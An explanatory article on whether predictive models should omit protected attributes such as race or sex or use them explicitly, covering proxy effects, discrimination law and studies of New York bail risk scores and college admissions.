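# Leaving protected attributes out of predictive models or modelling them explicitly

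## The two strategies and what each does to a prediction

A predictive model uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether police will arrest a defendant again after release, or how much a driver will cost an insurer. Fitting a model means using a statistical procedure to work out a rule from past cases, and scoring means applying that rule to new people. Banks, courts, insurers, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use the scores to make decisions about people. In most of these settings, the law restricts different treatment on grounds of race, sex, age and similar traits, which are called protected attributes.

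Protected attributes often help to predict the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in many US jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories. A permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy for it. The standard example is a home address, which is a good predictor of race in a segregated city.

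Someone who wants to keep a model from discriminating can withhold the protected attribute, and perhaps its proxies, or give the model the attribute and control how it affects the output. Withholding is more intuitive, and Žliobaitė (2017) reports in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that lawyers insist on it. According to Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, researchers mostly think poorly of it because a model can reconstruct the attribute from the remaining inputs.

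### Blind and aware models

A blind model is one whose builders deliberately leave out the protected attribute, both when fitting the model and when scoring people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, a guide for practitioners, describes this as the most basic fairness measure. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish deliberate omission from cases where an organisation never had the data or is not allowed to collect them.

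In proxy removal, the builders also drop or alter permitted inputs because those inputs reveal the attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly every input in common use correlates at least a little with group membership, so proxy removal has no natural stopping point. Some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, are ones most people would call legitimate.

An aware model receives the protected attribute at some stage, and it matters a good deal which stage.

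The earliest stage at which a protected attribute can be used is fitting. The procedure uses each past person's race or sex to work out the weights, but the finished model need not require that information about new people. Žliobaitė recommends one such method, estimate-then-average, which fits the model with the attribute included and then scores everyone using the same average value for it.

When a model uses race or sex to score people, each person's estimate depends partly on their own race or sex. Wisconsin's courts use recidivism tools that differ for men and women, so a man and a woman with identical records can receive different scores.

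The attribute can also be used only to test or constrain the output of a model that is otherwise blind. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out a well-known test called equalized odds. A lending model passes if people who will repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and people who will default also have the same chance in every group. If a model fails, Hardt and colleagues leave it unchanged and adjust its output using only the score and the person's group, with a different cut-off for each group where necessary. Testing requires the attribute only for a sample of past cases, but the adjustment requires it for every new applicant, so a blind score with group cut-offs becomes an aware system at the point of decision.

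### Where the names come from

"Awareness" originally had a different meaning in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposed that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. The paper assumes a task-specific distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y. For lending, it would measure how much they differ in creditworthiness. The classifier M gives each person x a probability for each possible outcome, written M(x), and it is fair if the distance between M(x) and M(y) never exceeds d(x, y). Two applicants who are almost equally creditworthy must then have almost the same chance of a loan.

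"Awareness" in the title refers to this distance. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, though they conceded that justifying any particular distance was among the hardest parts of their scheme. The condition doesn't refer to race or sex, so a model that never sees a protected attribute can still satisfy fairness through awareness in the original sense. Most writers now call the idea individual fairness, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for organisations that hold no demographic data.

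The opposite term comes partly from the same paper, whose appendix criticises "fairness through blindness" because of redundant encoding, meaning that other data often contain the attribute indirectly. Deleting the sex and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile does not hide that a man is gay, because the declared preferences of his male friends predict it. Hardt and colleagues raised the same objection in 2016 to "fairness through unawareness", which is now the standard label. Legal scholars use the term anti-classification. "Awareness" has since broadened to mean any deliberate use of a protected attribute, which is the sense that matters when choosing between blind and aware models.

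### The proxy effect

Redundant encoding means that a blind model can recover some of what its builders withheld. For a linear model, a short derivation shows how much. Suppose that

risk = b0 + b1·x + b2·a

where x is a permitted input, a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and b1 and b2 are the weights that an aware model finds. Now the builder leaves a out. People with different values of x still differ, on average, in a. Write the best straight-line guess of a from x as c + d·x, where the slope d is the covariance of x and a divided by the variance of x. Putting the guess in place of a gives

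risk ≈ (b0 + b2·c) + (b1 + b2·d)·x

Leaving out the protected attribute changes the weight on x from b1 to b1 + b2·d. The added term, b2·d, is the proxy effect, the weight a permitted input gains only because the protected attribute is missing. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Collecting more data does not remove it. It disappears only if the attribute makes no difference once x is known (b2 = 0) or if x is unrelated to the attribute (d = 0).

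Žliobaitė illustrates this with an invented society where everyone's monthly salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants, who also tend to have less schooling. A regression that omits ethnicity predicts a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education. The extra 28 per year appears because the regression attributes the penalty on immigrants to lack of education. It therefore also predicts salaries that are too low for natives who left school early.

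Estimate-then-average corrects the weight on schooling. The regression with ethnicity recovers the true 100 per year, and the builder then replaces the ethnicity term with its average of −250 for everybody. A person with one year of schooling gets a recommended salary of 850 under this method and 730 under the blind model. Researchers have since applied the method to pretrial release in New York, and insurance mathematics has a general pricing formula based on the same principle.

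### A worked example

In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, and the single input is whether a person's record has a flag. The flag appears on the records of 20% of A and 60% of B. A person's true risk is 10%, plus 10 percentage points if they have the flag and another 10 if they belong to B.

An aware model that uses group in scoring gets every case right: 10% for A without the flag and 20% with it, and 20% and 30% for B. For the blind model, the slope d is B's share of the people with the flag (three in four) minus its share of those without it (one in three), or about 0.42. This raises the flag's weight from 10 points to 14.2, so the blind model gives 13.3% to everyone without the flag and 27.5% to everyone with it. Estimate-then-average keeps the flag at its true 10 points and adds 5 points for everybody, which is half of the 10 points for belonging to B. If a builder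 removes the flag as a proxy, the only prediction left is the overall average, 19%.

| Model | A, no flag | A, flag | B, no flag | B, flag | Gap between group averages (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware in scoring | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Blind | 13.3 | 27.5 | 13.3 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Estimate-then-average | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| Blind, flag removed | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 69 |

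The actual gap between the groups is 14 points. Membership of B accounts for 10 of them, and the flag accounts for the other 4 because it adds 10 points and is 40 percentage points more common in B. The blind model predicts a gap of 5.7 points, which combines the flag's 4 points with a proxy effect of 1.7. Estimate-then-average removes the proxy effect and raises the error only from 20.8 to 25. Removing the flag eliminates the predicted gap but more than triples the blind model's error.

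The averages don't show how the models treat individuals. A member of A with the flag and a member of B without it both have a true risk of 20%, but the blind model predicts 27.5% for the first and 13.3% for the second. If people with the same true risk count as similar, this is the kind of treatment that Dwork and colleagues set out to rule out. The aware model passes their test, and so, trivially, does the model that gives everyone 19%.

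Whether the blind model helps group B depends on the organisation's cutoff. If the organisation accepts everyone whose score is below 22%, both models accept 40% of B, but the aware model accepts all of A while the blind model rejects the flagged fifth. At a cutoff of 16%, the aware model accepts 80% of A and nobody from B, while the blind model still accepts 80% of A and 40% of B.

In both cases estimate-then-average accepts the same people as the blind model, because with one input both must rank unflagged people as safer than flagged people. The proxy effect can change the ranking only when a model has several inputs. It then inflates the weight on inputs that track group membership relative to the others.

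### What counts as a proxy

Broadly defined, a proxy is any permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, but many writers want a narrower definition. Tschantz surveys the competing definitions and builds them from a few simple relationships.

The most basic relationship is capacity, which means that the input can predict the attribute. Almost every input meets this condition, and whether it does can depend on the population. Tschantz imagines an input that is uncorrelated with race across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta. Capacity alone would also make a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele a proxy for race, because the two are correlated, yet few people would say that a model predicting sickle-cell anaemia uses the test that way. A second relationship, use, requires that the model's output respond to the input.

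Substitution is stricter. An input substitutes for the protected attribute if the model relies on it because the attribute is unavailable. To measure this, an auditor fits the model with and without the attribute and compares the input's weight. In the worked example, the flag's weight falls from 14.2 to 10 once group is included, so 4.2 points of the original weight came from acting as a proxy for group. Tschantz warns that this comparison can mislead because some fitting methods spread weight over inputs that carry the same information, which makes two interchangeable inputs look like proxies for each other.

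Legal definitions tend to treat an input as a proxy if the decision maker intends it to stand in for the protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this definition is useful for human decision makers but ill-suited to algorithms. Tschantz does not endorse any single definition.

The disagreement affects how people remove proxies. Someone who defines proxies by capacity will drop the flag, which gives an error of 69, while someone who defines them by substitution will reduce its weight by only 4.2 points, as estimate-then-average does, which gives an error of 25.

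### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law rests on two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification. European Union law makes a roughly parallel distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a 2022 textbook chapter, sets out the procedure in employment cases. The plaintiff first shows that selection rates differ between groups. Under the federal guideline, a rate below four fifths of the other group's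 is a warning sign. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well and discriminate less. The doctrine comes from statutes covering areas such as employment and housing, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds the state, has no equivalent.

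The law on disparate treatment gives designers a reason to leave protected attributes out of their models. A model that takes race as an input explicitly treats people differently by race, and when a government body does this, courts automatically apply heightened scrutiny. Removing the attribute is easy to do and easy to document for a regulator. It is not a complete defence, because deliberately using a proxy to exclude a group is also disparate treatment. Southern states once used literacy tests in this way to keep Black citizens from voting.

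Disparate impact pushes designers towards awareness because they need to know who belongs to which group, both to compare selection rates and to search for a less discriminatory alternative. In the worked example, the blind model with a limit of 22% accepts 80% of A and 40% of B. B's rate is half of A's, far below the four-fifths threshold, even though the model has no group column.

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that leaving out a protected attribute that has predictive value will generally produce an unjustified disparate impact. Their evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score that ignores sex. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that relied on the score would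 detain women while releasing more dangerous men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sex-specific tool because it promoted accuracy, but did not decide whether it violated equal protection.

The two doctrines can conflict, and the usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam because Black firefighters had passed at a lower rate than white ones and it feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have qualified sued for disparate treatment and won. The legal scholar Pauline Kim reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that it should not apply to an employer who changes a procedure in advance, because these firefighters had already spent time and money preparing. On that reading, a designer has some room to use protected attributes while building a model. The textbook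 chapter compares using an attribute in training to a general policy and using it in scoring to an individual decision, but adds that this technical distinction does not settle what is legal.

Some designers try to satisfy both doctrines at once. They use the attribute during fitting to force group outcomes closer together, but the finished model scores people without it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested this on 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be longer among women. The constrained model came close to equal hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would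 have hired, and hired some long-haired men.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that this approach can never be more accurate than using the attribute openly. For any chosen pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule selects the best-qualified people within each group, which generally requires a separate cut-off for each. A model without group as an input can select the extra women only through inputs that correlate with being a woman. If those inputs reveal sex completely, the model can reproduce the separate cut-offs exactly, and then it is hard to see why the law should treat it more leniently than a model that uses sex openly.

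### Label bias

So far we have treated the recorded outcome as the truth, but it is often wrong. Courts care about future crimes, but the data record arrests, and Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, above all for minor drug crimes. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups.

Biased records can reverse the ranking in the worked example. Suppose the outcome is rearrest and the extra 10 points for B reflect only heavier policing. Actual reoffending is then 10% without the flag and 20% with it, in both groups. The data are the same, so the fitted models don't change. But measured against actual offending, the aware model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 50, the worst of the four. The blind model's error is 29.2, because part of the policing difference reaches it through the flag. Estimate-then-average has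 an error of 25, because it overpredicts by 5 points for everyone. If the builder knows that the records for A are accurate and sets the group term to A's value instead of the average, the error drops to zero. Žliobaitė makes the same point about salaries, where the right constant depends on which group's figures one believes.

This repair works only if the flag means the same thing in both groups, and a record of past arrests may not. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with the same number of prior arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model with access to the neighbourhood will correctly rate this person as more likely to be arrested again, but a court will read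 the score as a sign of more future crime, which is wrong if neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour.

In their simulations, adding the neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of offending whenever the neighbourhood's own effect on behaviour was small. They derive a general condition for models that are linear in the input concerned. The input should be left out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This is an argument for removing a proxy on grounds of accuracy alone. It does not apply when the errors in the record are purely random, in which case more inputs still help.

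The condition is hard to apply because only one of the two correlations, between neighbourhood and arrests, can be measured from arrest data. The correlation between neighbourhood and crimes that never reach the police has to be estimated from surveys or assumed. Many practitioners avoid the question by changing the outcome to arrests for violent crime, where they believe the police record depends less on who the offender is.

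## Pretrial release in New York

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed estimate-then-average and tried it on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US programme for unemployed workers that dates from 1993. According to Smith, Berger and Noel, the programme ranks unemployment insurance claimants by their expected time out of work or their probability of using up their benefits. Olsen, Kelso and colleagues explain that states refer the claimants with the highest scores to mandatory services.

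Some inputs to models of this kind, such as zip codes and credit scores, are legal but contentious. Dropping a zip code, like dropping the flag in the worked example, removes real information along with the proxy effect. Pope and Sydnor found that their method removed the proxy effects while keeping accuracy that dropping the inputs would have lost.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to criminal courts, where judges consult risk scores when they decide whom to hold in jail before trial. They made one change. Pope and Sydnor had sorted inputs into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious ones, but Yang and Dobbie thought people would not agree on the sorting, so they counted every proxy effect of race as unwarranted, whichever input it came from.

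### What existing risk tools leave out

Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight tools in use in policing, pretrial decisions, sentencing and parole. All eight left out race and used past crime in some form, but their designers disagreed about nearly all the other inputs. COMPAS uses education and employment, while the US Parole Commission removed both from its own score because they correlated heavily with race. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race predicted reoffending well but left it out, accepting some loss of accuracy, because it considered race a proxy for poverty, bad schools and scarce work, which it could not measure.

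The most common pretrial tool is the Public Safety Assessment, developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. At least forty jurisdictions had adopted it by 2020, including Chicago and Phoenix. It estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date and whether police will arrest him again before trial. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age, whether another charge was pending at the time of the offence, whether the current charge is violent, three facts about past convictions, two about past failures to appear, and whether he has been in prison. It excludes race, sex, education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood.

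Its designers wanted to exclude any factor that would lead courts to treat people differently because of race, sex or status, and they did not think they had to choose between accuracy and fair treatment. Whether the exclusions achieve this depends on how strongly the remaining inputs, above all criminal history, act as proxies for the excluded factors.

### The New York data

Yang and Dobbie tested this on records from New York City, where a defendant's first court appearance, the arraignment, averages about six minutes. At the time, New York law let judges setting bail consider only whether the defendant would return to court, not whether he was dangerous. Yang and Dobbie therefore predicted failure to appear.

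The study started from all 1,460,462 arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. It kept felony and misdemeanour cases against non-Hispanic Black and white men that the court did not settle at arraignment, which left 379,048 cases with complete records. The defendant was released before trial in about 70% of these. Only those 264,379 cases show whether a defendant would return to court, since a jailed defendant cannot skip it. Black men made up 76% of this final sample. They failed to appear in 16% of their cases, and white men in 10%.

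The model had eleven inputs, chosen to resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment as far as the data allowed. One of them, the average income of the county where the arrest took place, is similar to the neighbourhood information that the Public Safety Assessment excludes. The results therefore come from a tool of the same general type and are not a direct test of the Public Safety Assessment.

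All eleven inputs correlated with race, though with a quarter of a million cases even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Property charges appeared in 9% of Black defendants' cases and 10% of white defendants' cases, but other differences were large. Black defendants had missed court 1.89 times before on average, compared with 0.86 times for white defendants, and 4% of Black defendants faced a drink-driving charge, compared with 12% of white defendants. Strictly removing proxies for race would have left no inputs. The research director of Philadelphia's probation department had concluded in 2012 that if you removed everything correlated with race, "you couldn't use anything."

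### How the weights moved

Yang and Dobbie fitted three versions of the model, one with race, one without it, and one on white defendants only. Some of the weights are below, in percentage points of risk.

| Input | Fitted with race | Fitted without race | Fitted on white defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | +3.5 | – | – |
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Drink-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 | −4.2 |
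| Drug charge | −3.8 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 |
| Each prior felony conviction | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Each prior failure to appear | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.8 |

A Black defendant was 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than a white defendant with the same values on the other inputs. Leaving race out changed the weight on a drink-driving charge the most, from −6.4 to −7.2. Men facing that charge were disproportionately white, so in the model without race the charge was also a proxy for being white and lowered the score by a further 0.8 points. Dividing 0.8 by 3.5 gives about 0.23, which means a man with a drink-driving charge was roughly 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than a man who matched him on the other inputs.

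Yang and Dobbie built on these weights to create two models that use race in fitting but do not require the race of a new defendant.

One method is estimate-then-average, or "colorblinding inputs" in the paper's terms. Since 76% of the sample is Black, using the average value for race adds 76% of 3.5 points, or about 2.7 points, to every score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so any difference from the blind model in who is released comes from the corrected weights on the other inputs.

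The other model, "minorities as whites", estimates its weights from the 63,880 white defendants' cases and applies them to everybody. In New York, these weights differed from those of estimate-then-average because the inputs did not predict failure to appear equally well in both groups. Age mattered less than half as much among white defendants, and a property charge raised their risk but lowered the risk in the sample as a whole.

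### Who would have gone free

To compare the models, Yang and Dobbie ranked the defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing the lowest-risk 50%, 70% or 90% of them. They then counted how many of those released were Black and how many had missed court.

| Simulated release | Race used in scoring | Blind | Estimate-then-average | White-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of those released, 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
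| Black share of those released, 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Black share of those released, 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Failure to appear, 50% | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| Failure to appear, 70% | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
| Failure to appear, 90% | 12.58% | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

If the court releases half of all defendants using the model that includes race, 41.9% of Black defendants and 75.3% of white defendants go free. The rates are 45.8% and 63.1% with the blind model, and 46.4% and 61.3% with estimate-then-average. Removing race from the score accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, and correcting the proxy effects reduces it slightly further. The white-only fit gives less consistent results. At a 70% release rate, slightly fewer Black defendants go free with it than with the blind model.

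Yang and Dobbie estimate that at a 50% release rate, estimate-then-average would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with 76 more failures to appear. Both numbers look about twice as high as they should be. They match the percentage differences multiplied by all 379,048 cases, but the percentages refer to the people released, who are only half of that total. Multiplying by that half instead gives about 1,700 more cases in which a Black defendant is released and about 38 more failures to appear.

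### Why the differences are small

When a model leaves out race, the proxy effect can shift only the weight that race would have had onto other inputs, and in New York that weight was 3.5 points. Yang and Dobbie give an invented example with 100 defendants in which race matters far more. In it, being Black adds 33 points to the risk of missing court, and leaving race out raises the weight on a criminal record from 54 points to 71. The gap between the groups' average predicted risks is 60 points when the model scores by race, 35 when it leaves race out, and 27 under estimate-then-average. In the New York data, leaving race out moved none of the eleven weights by more than 0.8 points, so most defendants kept roughly the same place in the ranking.

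The failure rates differ even less, because race adds very little to what the other inputs predict. The blind model accounts for 4.3% of the variation in who misses court, and the model with race accounts for 4.5%. These predictions are weak but still useful, since releasing half the defendants at random would produce a failure rate of about 15%, and using any of the four models lowers it to about 8.4%. Defendants on whom two models disagree are usually close to the cut-off and have similar risks, so exchanging one such defendant for another changes the racial make-up of the released group more than it changes the number of missed court dates.

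The only visible loss of accuracy occurs with the model fitted only to white defendants, at a 90% release rate. Of those released, 12.9% miss court, compared with 12.6% under the other models. At this rate the model must identify the riskiest tenth of defendants, and it does this less well when its weights are estimated without three quarters of the sample.

### The equal protection argument

Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, a state that classifies people by race faces strict scrutiny, so it must show that its policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a rule doesn't mention race, a challenger has to prove that officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. A risk score that omits race is therefore hard to challenge, even if its other inputs are strong proxies for race, while a score that uses race exposes the state to a lawsuit.

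In 2020 Yang and Dobbie found no precedent on how these rules apply to predictive algorithms. Most legal scholars thought that using race as an input would be unconstitutional. *Buck v. Davis* (2017) supported that view, since the Supreme Court called it "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race.

A few scholars disagreed, including J.C. Oleson, who argued that scoring by race could survive strict scrutiny because preventing crime is a compelling interest and a model without race predicts less well. The New York results weaken this argument. At a 50% release rate, using race in the score lowers the failure rate only from 8.38% to 8.35%, a small gain to justify releasing 75% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants. Oleson also relied on an analogy with race-conscious university admissions, which the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling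 against such admissions has since undercut.

Yang and Dobbie defend a narrower use of race, only in fitting the model. They argue mainly that equal protection forbids treating people differently because of race, and that their two models always give a Black and a white defendant with the same record the same score. A model fitted without race also gives both defendants the same score, but its weights are partly a product of race. In their view, using race to correct the weights serves the purpose of equal protection better than ignoring race does.

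Yang and Dobbie add that strict scrutiny does not apply every time the state considers race. Federal courts have allowed police to use race in describing a suspect and have allowed the census to ask about it. In cases about electoral districts, the Supreme Court has said that awareness of race does not trigger strict scrutiny unless race overrides the other principles for drawing a district. In both of Yang and Dobbie's models, race is one factor among many during fitting and is not used in decisions about individuals. They also appeal to a different theory of equal protection, which holds that the wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down, not classification as such. Under that theory, a step that reduces harm to Black defendants is easy to defend.

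One objection is that this process still uses race. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz wrote that this kind of process "explicitly discriminates" by group to stop people from feeling the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reject that description because no defendant's own race affects his score.

That answer is stronger for estimate-then-average than for the white-only fit, which discards three quarters of the available records because the defendants in them were Black. Even for estimate-then-average, the comparison with the census is limited, because officials here don't just collect racial data but use it to change a formula that affects who goes to jail. A man with a drink-driving charge gets less credit for it than he would under the blind model because of the racial make-up of the men who face that charge. However, neither model aims at a particular number of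 Black releases, and the designers set the weights before any new defendant appears. Under the narrow reading of *Ricci* that Pauline Kim proposed for employers, changes made in advance are permissible.

Lawmakers could also regulate proxy effects without treating all of them as wrongful. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that they cap each input's proxy power and adjust the caps as courts learn more. Effects as small as those in New York might well fall below such a cap. New York's 2019 bail law requires risk tools to be free of bias due to race or sex. A model with proxy effects might fail this requirement even though neither is an input.

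### Biased records

Once a model is free of the direct and proxy effects of race, Yang and Dobbie consider any remaining gap between the groups warranted. Not everyone will accept this standard of fairness. Estimate-then-average leaves a gap of 15 points between the release rates of Black and white defendants, and part of it may come from the way police and courts produced the records.

Failure to appear is probably less exposed to label bias than rearrest, because the court records an absence directly and police patrols have less influence on it. Policing can still affect the model's inputs, since someone whom the police arrest often has more court dates and so more chances to miss one. Black defendants in the sample had on average one more prior failure to appear than white defendants. At 2.4 points for each failure, this adds about 2.5 points to their average predicted risk, which replacing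 everyone's race with the average does not remove.

The white-only fit is partly a response to this problem. If policing distorts the records of Black defendants but not those of white defendants, the model can learn from white defendants' cases how a criminal record really relates to future behaviour, and so learn correct weights. But it then applies those weights to Black defendants' records, which are still distorted. If over-policing has given a Black defendant an extra failure to appear, the white-only fit adds 2.8 points for it, more than the other models add.

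Correct weights help more when the outcome is the main source of bias. Yang and Dobbie repeated the simulation with rearrest as the outcome, although New York judges could not lawfully consider it when setting bail. At a 50% release rate, Black defendants made up 58.6% of those released with race in the score, 66.0% under the blind model, 66.8% under estimate-then-average and 68.0% under the white-only fit. The white-only fit exceeded the blind model by 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 points when the outcome was failure to appear. A larger gap would be expected if arrests of Black men overstated their offending, but it would also occur if the inputs predicted rearrest differently in the two groups for some other reason.

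Yang and Dobbie concede that their models do not directly correct errors in the outcome, and they know of no systematic way to correct errors in the inputs. They recommend choosing outcomes and inputs that are less affected by these errors.

### Comparing defendants with the same misconduct potential

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, went back to New York's bail courts with a different definition of discrimination. They ask what a defendant would do if a judge released him, and call this his misconduct potential. Misconduct here means missing court or a new arrest. A model discriminates if it gives Black defendants higher scores, on average, than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The measure is the number Δ in the regression

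score = α + Δ·(Black) + φ·(misconduct potential) + error

where Black is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. For a yes-or-no decision, a gap of this kind is a departure from equalized odds.

If the model is linear, the gap is a sum over its inputs:

Δ = Γ1·β1 + Γ2·β2 + …

Each β is the model's weight on an input. Each Γ is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants average 0.5 more prior failures to appear than white defendants who would behave the same way if released. If the model adds 2.4 points for each prior failure to appear, this input contributes 1.2 points to Δ.

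In this formula, estimate-then-average changes the β terms but not the Γ terms. A model can therefore be free of proxy effects in Yang and Dobbie's sense and still give higher scores to Black defendants who pose no greater risk.

Arnold and colleagues therefore correct the inputs by regressing each one on race, holding misconduct potential fixed, and subtracting the part due to race. They then fit the model on the adjusted inputs. In the example, every Black defendant's count of prior failures would fall by 0.5. The adjustment makes every Γ term zero, so any linear model built on the adjusted inputs has a Δ of zero.

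Holding misconduct potential fixed is essential. The legal scholar Talia Gillis had shown that a method that selects its own inputs may include race in one sample and omit it in the next, which leaves estimate-then-average without a stable race weight. In response, Yang and Dobbie had proposed a simpler adjustment for machine-learning models, which removes each input's correlation with race before the algorithm uses it. Arnold and colleagues point out that adjustments of this kind generally fail their test unless race is unrelated to misconduct potential. If the groups differ in how often they miss court, the adjustment removes that real difference along with the distortion, creating a gap in the opposite direction.

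Their own definition is also contestable. They acknowledge that algorithmic unfairness has many competing definitions and that no model can generally satisfy all of them, so a model with a Δ of zero will usually count as biased under some other definition.

### Defendants whom judges detained

It is unknown whether defendants who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Yang and Dobbie could therefore fit their models only on released defendants, and they note that this may bias the models' weights.

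The bias could arise if judges detain men with long records unless something in the hearing reassures them. The men they release would then be safer than most men with long records, and a model fitted on them would underestimate the risk associated with a long record in general. If judges are also quicker to detain Black defendants, the released Black defendants have passed a stricter test than the released white ones. The model's weight on race would then be wrong too, as would any correction that depends on it.

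New York assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Arnold and colleagues use this to estimate the misconduct rate of all defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in her cases would be a good estimate, because her cases are a fair sample of the whole. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from the judges who do. In an invented example, misconduct among released defendants is 22% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 25% for those who release 80% and 28% for those who release 90%, which suggests a rate of about 31% for a judge who released everyone. The same extrapolation gives the correlations between misconduct, race and the inputs, which are all that a linear model needs.

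With this correction, Arnold and colleagues found that every input they examined differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points, or 8%, higher than white defendants with the same potential. Their adjusted model removed the gap and reduced mean squared error by 12.1%. They call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy comes from the correction for missing outcomes, which a blind model could also use.

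The method depends on extrapolating to a judge more lenient than any in the data. It also assumes that recorded misconduct is accurate. Where misconduct means a new arrest, a defendant's measured potential for misconduct depends partly on how likely the police are to stop him. The method corrects for missing outcomes but leaves this kind of error in the recorded ones.

It also uses race at a later stage than estimate-then-average does. The court has to know whether a new defendant is Black to subtract the race component from his inputs, so a Black and a white defendant with identical records will generally receive different scores. That gives up the feature on which Yang and Dobbie based their constitutional defence. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal standing of their models as unclear. Equal average scores for people with equal misconduct potential reduce the risk of a disparate impact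 claim, but the explicit use of race increases the risk of a disparate treatment claim.

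## College admissions in the United States

Selective American colleges could consider an applicant's race as one factor among many in admissions until 29 June 2023, when the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina. By then, economists and computer scientists had made admissions a main example in their arguments for using protected attributes to score people. Yang and Dobbie's work on bail, by contrast, used race to fit the model but not to score new defendants.

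### Predicting college grades

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) examined how the admitted class changes when the model that predicts applicants' college grades can use their race. They used data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders until 2000, when they were in their mid-twenties. Kleinberg and colleagues limited their analysis to the 4,274 non-Hispanic white and 469 Black participants who had attended a four-year college. The public version of the data has no SAT or ACT scores, but it includes high-school records and scores from the survey's own tests in mathematics, reading, science and social studies.

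From these records Kleinberg and colleagues built three predictors of college grades, one with race as an input and one without it. For the third, they adjusted the high-school data so that Black and white students had the same average on every input, which is a form of proxy removal. They then ranked Black and white students on separate lists and simulated admitting different numbers from each. Going further down the list of Black applicants makes the class more diverse but also raises the share of students with a college grade average below 2.75.

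Suppose the college accepts a class in which 14% of students have grades that low. Black students, who were about 10% of the sample, then make up 7% of the class with the blind predictor, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% with the aware predictor.

The aware predictor does better because it ranks Black students more accurately against each other. It placed some of them in the safest tenth of students, while the blind predictor put them in the ninth of ten risk groups. A college that uses the blind predictor therefore rejects Black applicants who would have done well and admits others who go on to struggle.

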